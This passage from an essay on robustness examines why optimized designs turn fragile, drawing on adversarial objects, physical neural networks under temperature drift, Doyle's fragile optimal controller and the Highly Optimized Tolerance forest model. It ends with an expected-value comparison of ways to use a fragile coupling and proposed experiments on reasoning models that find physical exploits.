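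Athalye and colleagues found a similar tradeoff for robustness, since a wider range of views generally required a larger change to the object. They point out that some ranges are impossible to cover, such as one in which every pixel is replaced at random, and that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range. Within the range, the model can be crude. The team didn't know what colour errors a particular print would have, but they only needed to specify how large the errors might be.

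Both teams knew the gradients of the network they attacked, so that knowledge doesn't explain the difference between them. The turtle's designers added a range of conditions, which is a move from the left column to the right in the earlier two-by-two table. A blind search could also have sampled many views, but the model made new ones very easy to produce. Athalye's team note that a rival method used real photographs, and that taking enough of them for each object could be expensive or infeasible.

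Eight years later, Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still described adversarial examples as a huge risk to AI in automated driving, so changing viewpoints had evidently not resolved the concern.

### Training on a model and training on the device

An attacker with a copy of a neural network has an unusually good model of it. People who build physical neural networks rarely have such an accurate model of their devices. An ordinary neural network passes its input through a series of adjustable calculations called layers, and a physical neural network replaces some or all of these calculations with a physical process, such as light passing through a crystal. Building one poses the same problem as building an exploit that relies on physics, because both require getting a messy physical effect to do a precise job. The devices themselves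 aren't exploits, since their designers intend to use the physics.

Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, built a physical neural network that identified seven spoken vowels. The spectrum of an infrared laser pulse carried both the data and the adjustable settings. A crystal mixed the pulse's frequencies to produce blue light, and the blue spectrum became the input to the next layer. After five layers, the strongest of seven bands in the spectrum indicated the vowel.

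The team first trained the settings entirely in a digital model of the crystal. The model was very accurate and included the noise, but with these settings the real device reached only about 40% accuracy, compared with about 14% for guessing. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021), explains that errors build up from layer to layer in the simulation. For example, if the model added an error of 5% at each layer and each layer doubled the error it received, the total error after each of the five layers would be 5%, 15%, 35%, 75% and 155%.

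The team's other method ran every training example through the real device and measured its output. They used the digital model only to estimate how each setting should change to reduce the error. Accuracy rose to 93%. This method can work even when the model is quite inaccurate. In a simulated test where the model and the "device" differed by more than 20%, a network trained this way still recognised 99.1% of handwritten digits.

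Knowing the mechanism was therefore not enough to produce a working design, because small errors in a good model added up. Combining the model with trials on the device solved that problem. But the 93% was measured on the apparatus used in training, much as the tone circuit's perfect score was measured on the region of the chip where it evolved, so it doesn't show how well the system would work on a second device or at a higher temperature.

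*Metadevices that compute* (2026) notes the same weakness of model-only training in later devices that compute with light.

### When conditions change after training

Temperature can ruin a physical network even when its designer understands the physics well. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a network on a silicon chip, where tiny rings control how much light passes through. Heaters tune the rings, so stray heat changes the network's settings. The team deliberately trained with a crude model, measuring one ring, assuming the others were identical and ignoring the heat that rings pass to one another.

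With ordinary training, the model predicted 98% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits. The chip reached 80% at 22°C, the temperature at which the team had measured the ring, but its accuracy fell to as low as 7% when they varied the temperature between 21 and 23°C.

They then changed what the training program optimized. At each step, the program found the small change to the heater currents that would increase the error most, and adjusted the currents to reduce the error at that point. This led the program to a flat region, where small changes in current have little effect on the error. After this training, the chip scored 97% at 22°C and stayed accurate from 21 to 23°C. When the team removed the temperature control in a 20°C room, the chip scored 91%, compared with 52% after ordinary training.

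Flatness helps because, near the best setting, a shift of size δ in the most sensitive direction raises the error measure by about ½λδ², where λ is the curvature in that direction. The new training reduced λ from 746.8 to 1.17, a factor of about 640. A shift could therefore be about 25 times as large (the square root of 640) before it raised the error by the same amount.

The earlier split can also be applied roughly to these results. In the 20°C room, ordinary training fell 46 percentage points short of the model's prediction. The flat design used the same chip and the same effect, so at least 39 of those points were avoidable. The program did not model room temperature. It allowed only for small errors in the currents, which helped because warming a ring has much the same effect as raising its heater current.

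The team also simulated transferring a network from one optical chip to others with different manufacturing errors. One method that trained with the device in the loop reached 92.3% on the simulated chip it trained on, but only 58.6% on the others when their errors were large. Adding the search for flat regions to a device-in-the-loop method gave 96.1% on the training chip and 95.2% on the others. Feedback from a single device can therefore lead even an optimizer that uses a model to a solution that works well only on that device, as it can in hardware-tested evolution.

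Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, studied larger temperature changes on BrainScaleS-2, a chip that multiplies numbers by accumulating electric charge. They warmed the chip from about 40 to 90°C with a heat gun and compared its output with exact results. Random noise grew only a little relative to the signal. Most of the added error was systematic, because each artificial neuron drifted by its own amount and in its own direction.

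They then trained networks to recognise spoken words. Adding random noise in simulated training made the networks more robust, and varying the amount of noise helped slightly more. Training with the chip in the loop generally gave the best results, but the team did this only at about 40°C. The accuracy of these networks fell quickly when the chip became hotter than its calibration temperature. Calibrating at 80°C avoided much of this loss, because most of the tested temperatures were below 80°C.

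Summ and colleagues found the drift highly predictable and propose including it in the training model, along with separate measurements of each chip. This would use an understanding of the coupling to remove its brittleness. They have not yet shown that the approach works, and they tested only one chip.

Some circuits tolerate changes they were not trained on. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026) reports that transistor networks trained with identical components kept working when the components later differed by far more than a reference level of 10 millivolts in switching voltage and 0.5% in strength. But *Beyond Silicon* (2026), which covers many types of physical neural computing, lists drift, ageing and sensitivity to the surroundings as continuing obstacles to use outside the laboratory.

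### A controller that is optimal only for its model

Engineers have long known that optimizing for a model can create fragility. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle gave an example with two quantities, x₁ and x₂, that grow without limit unless something controls them. A motor acts on x₂, x₂ acts on x₁, and a sensor gives a noisy reading of x₁ only. Their rates of change are:

- rate of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
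- rate of x₂ = x₂ + m × u + w

Here u is the control signal, w is a random disturbance and m is the strength of the motor. The designer's model assumes that m is exactly 1.

The standard optimal controller for such a problem estimates x₁ and x₂ from the sensor readings and sets u to −f times the sum of the estimates. When a reading differs from its prediction, the controller corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the difference. The best values of f and d depend on how the designer weighs control effort against errors and on the relative sizes of the disturbance and the sensor noise, but both are always above 4. Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if:

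1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

If d and f are both 100, the system is stable only when m is between 0.9902 and 1.0001, so a motor just over 0.01% stronger than in the model makes it unstable. Even when d and f are close to 4, a motor 6.25% too strong makes the system unstable.

The weakness comes from the estimate of x₂. The controller can't measure x₂, so it estimates it partly by predicting the effect of its own signals. A large f makes the signals large, so a small error in the motor's strength produces a large error in the prediction. If a sensor measured both quantities exactly, the same rule with f = 100 would be stable for any m above 0.02.

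A different controller can also tolerate the error without another sensor. One example sets u to −25 times the reading minus 10 times its rate of change, smoothed over 0.01 time units. By the standard stability test, the system is then stable for any m above about 0.2. This controller would score worse on the designer's formula, partly because taking the rate of change amplifies sensor noise. The fragility was therefore avoidable with the same motor and sensor. It came from optimizing a formula that included random disturbances and sensor noise but treated the motor's strength as certain.

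Doyle concluded that designers have to check the stability margins of each such controller. He also suggested designing the estimator as though the system had extra noise, which makes it less than optimal. This resembles the later practice of adding noise when training analog networks.

### Highly optimized tolerance

Doyle later worked with the physicist Carlson on fragility in designs that do take uncertainty into account. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they use a simplified forest on a 32 × 32 grid, where each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands at random, and fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

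When trees are placed at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until about 59% of the cells are full. Above that density, most of the trees join into one mass that a single spark can destroy. A designer who knows where sparks are likely to land can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle also used a simple procedure that adds one tree at a time wherever it raises the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9.

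The best designs put many firebreaks where sparks are common and leave large unbroken blocks where they are rare. For example, suppose 100 trees stand in a row, 90% of sparks hit the first ten trees, and the owner can build one firebreak. The table gives the average number of trees burnt per spark.

| Position of the firebreak | Sparks as expected | Sparks spread evenly | A tree grows in the gap |
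|---|---|---|---|
| After tree 10 | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| After tree 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Because the owner knows where sparks usually land, putting the firebreak there lowers the expected loss, and by a lot if the forecast is right. But the result now depends on that knowledge staying correct, and this placement does far worse if sparks land evenly across the forest.

In the full model, Carlson and Doyle found that designs optimized for one pattern of sparks have disproportionately large fires under a uniform pattern. A single tree in a firebreak lets fire spread into the neighbouring block. In a random forest, by contrast, small changes don't affect the distribution of fire sizes. A designer can also protect against flaws and extra sparks, but doing so reduces yield.

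Carlson and Doyle say the simplified forest model doesn't realistically represent any particular system. Still, it weakens the claim that an informed optimizer avoids the brittleness caused by search. Such an optimizer can protect a design against the changes its model includes, but if it uses all the remaining freedom to raise the score, the design may be more vulnerable to other changes than a cruder one would be.

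### What to do with a fragile coupling

An informed optimizer can work around a coupling's weaknesses. It can stabilize the conditions, as Xu's team did with temperature control, or add redundancy. One of the physical networks Wright and colleagues built, for instance, averaged the predictions of seven separate networks. The optimizer can also wait for suitable conditions, if it can recognize them, or choose another route to the goal.

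The best choice depends on the cost of failure as well as the reliability of the coupling. Suppose a job is worth 100 if it succeeds, and a failure causes damage D. An option that costs c and succeeds with probability p has an expected value of:

p × 100 − (1 − p) × D − c

The probabilities and costs below are invented for illustration.

| Option | Cost | Chance of success | Value if D = 0 | Value if D = 500 |
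|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the coupling as it is | 5 | 60% | 55 | −145 |
| Stabilize it | 20 | 95% | 75 | 50 |
| Run three copies | 15 | 94% | 79 | 47 |
| Wait for good conditions | 15 | 95% | 80 | 55 |
| Use an ordinary method | 30 | 99% | 69 | 64 |

If failure does no damage, the best option is to wait and then use the fragile coupling, and three of the four ways of using the coupling beat the ordinary method. Waiting and the ordinary method are equally good when the damage from failure, D, is 275. When D is 500, the ordinary method is best and the optimizer should drop the coupling. If no ordinary method exists, the coupling is worth using even when D is 500, because waiting and then using it still has a value of 55.

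The figure for three copies holds only if one success is enough and the copies fail independently. If a warm room would disable all three at once, the chance of success returns to 60% and the value falls to 45 or −155. To tell independent failures from shared ones, an optimizer needs information about why the coupling fails.

A poor estimate of p can lead to a bad choice. Someone who had seen the coupling work only on the bench might put its chance of success at 100% and its value at 95, whatever the damage from failure, and would use it as it is. That choice is worth 25 less than the best option when failure is harmless, and 209 less when failure does 500 in damage. In the second case, understanding the coupling is very valuable even though the optimizer ends up not using it.

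In the vision, optics and control studies, people chose the model and the score, and a program or formula did the optimizing. A reasoning model that finds an exploit by itself would also have to decide which conditions to consider, and might leave out ones that matter. An experimenter could test this by giving a reasoning model and an evolutionary search the same device, task and number of trials, then scoring their best exploits on other devices and at other temperatures.

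An experimenter could fill all four cells of the earlier two-by-two table by running each optimizer under one set of conditions and then under several. They could also ask the reasoning model to predict, before the new tests, how much performance each exploit would lose.
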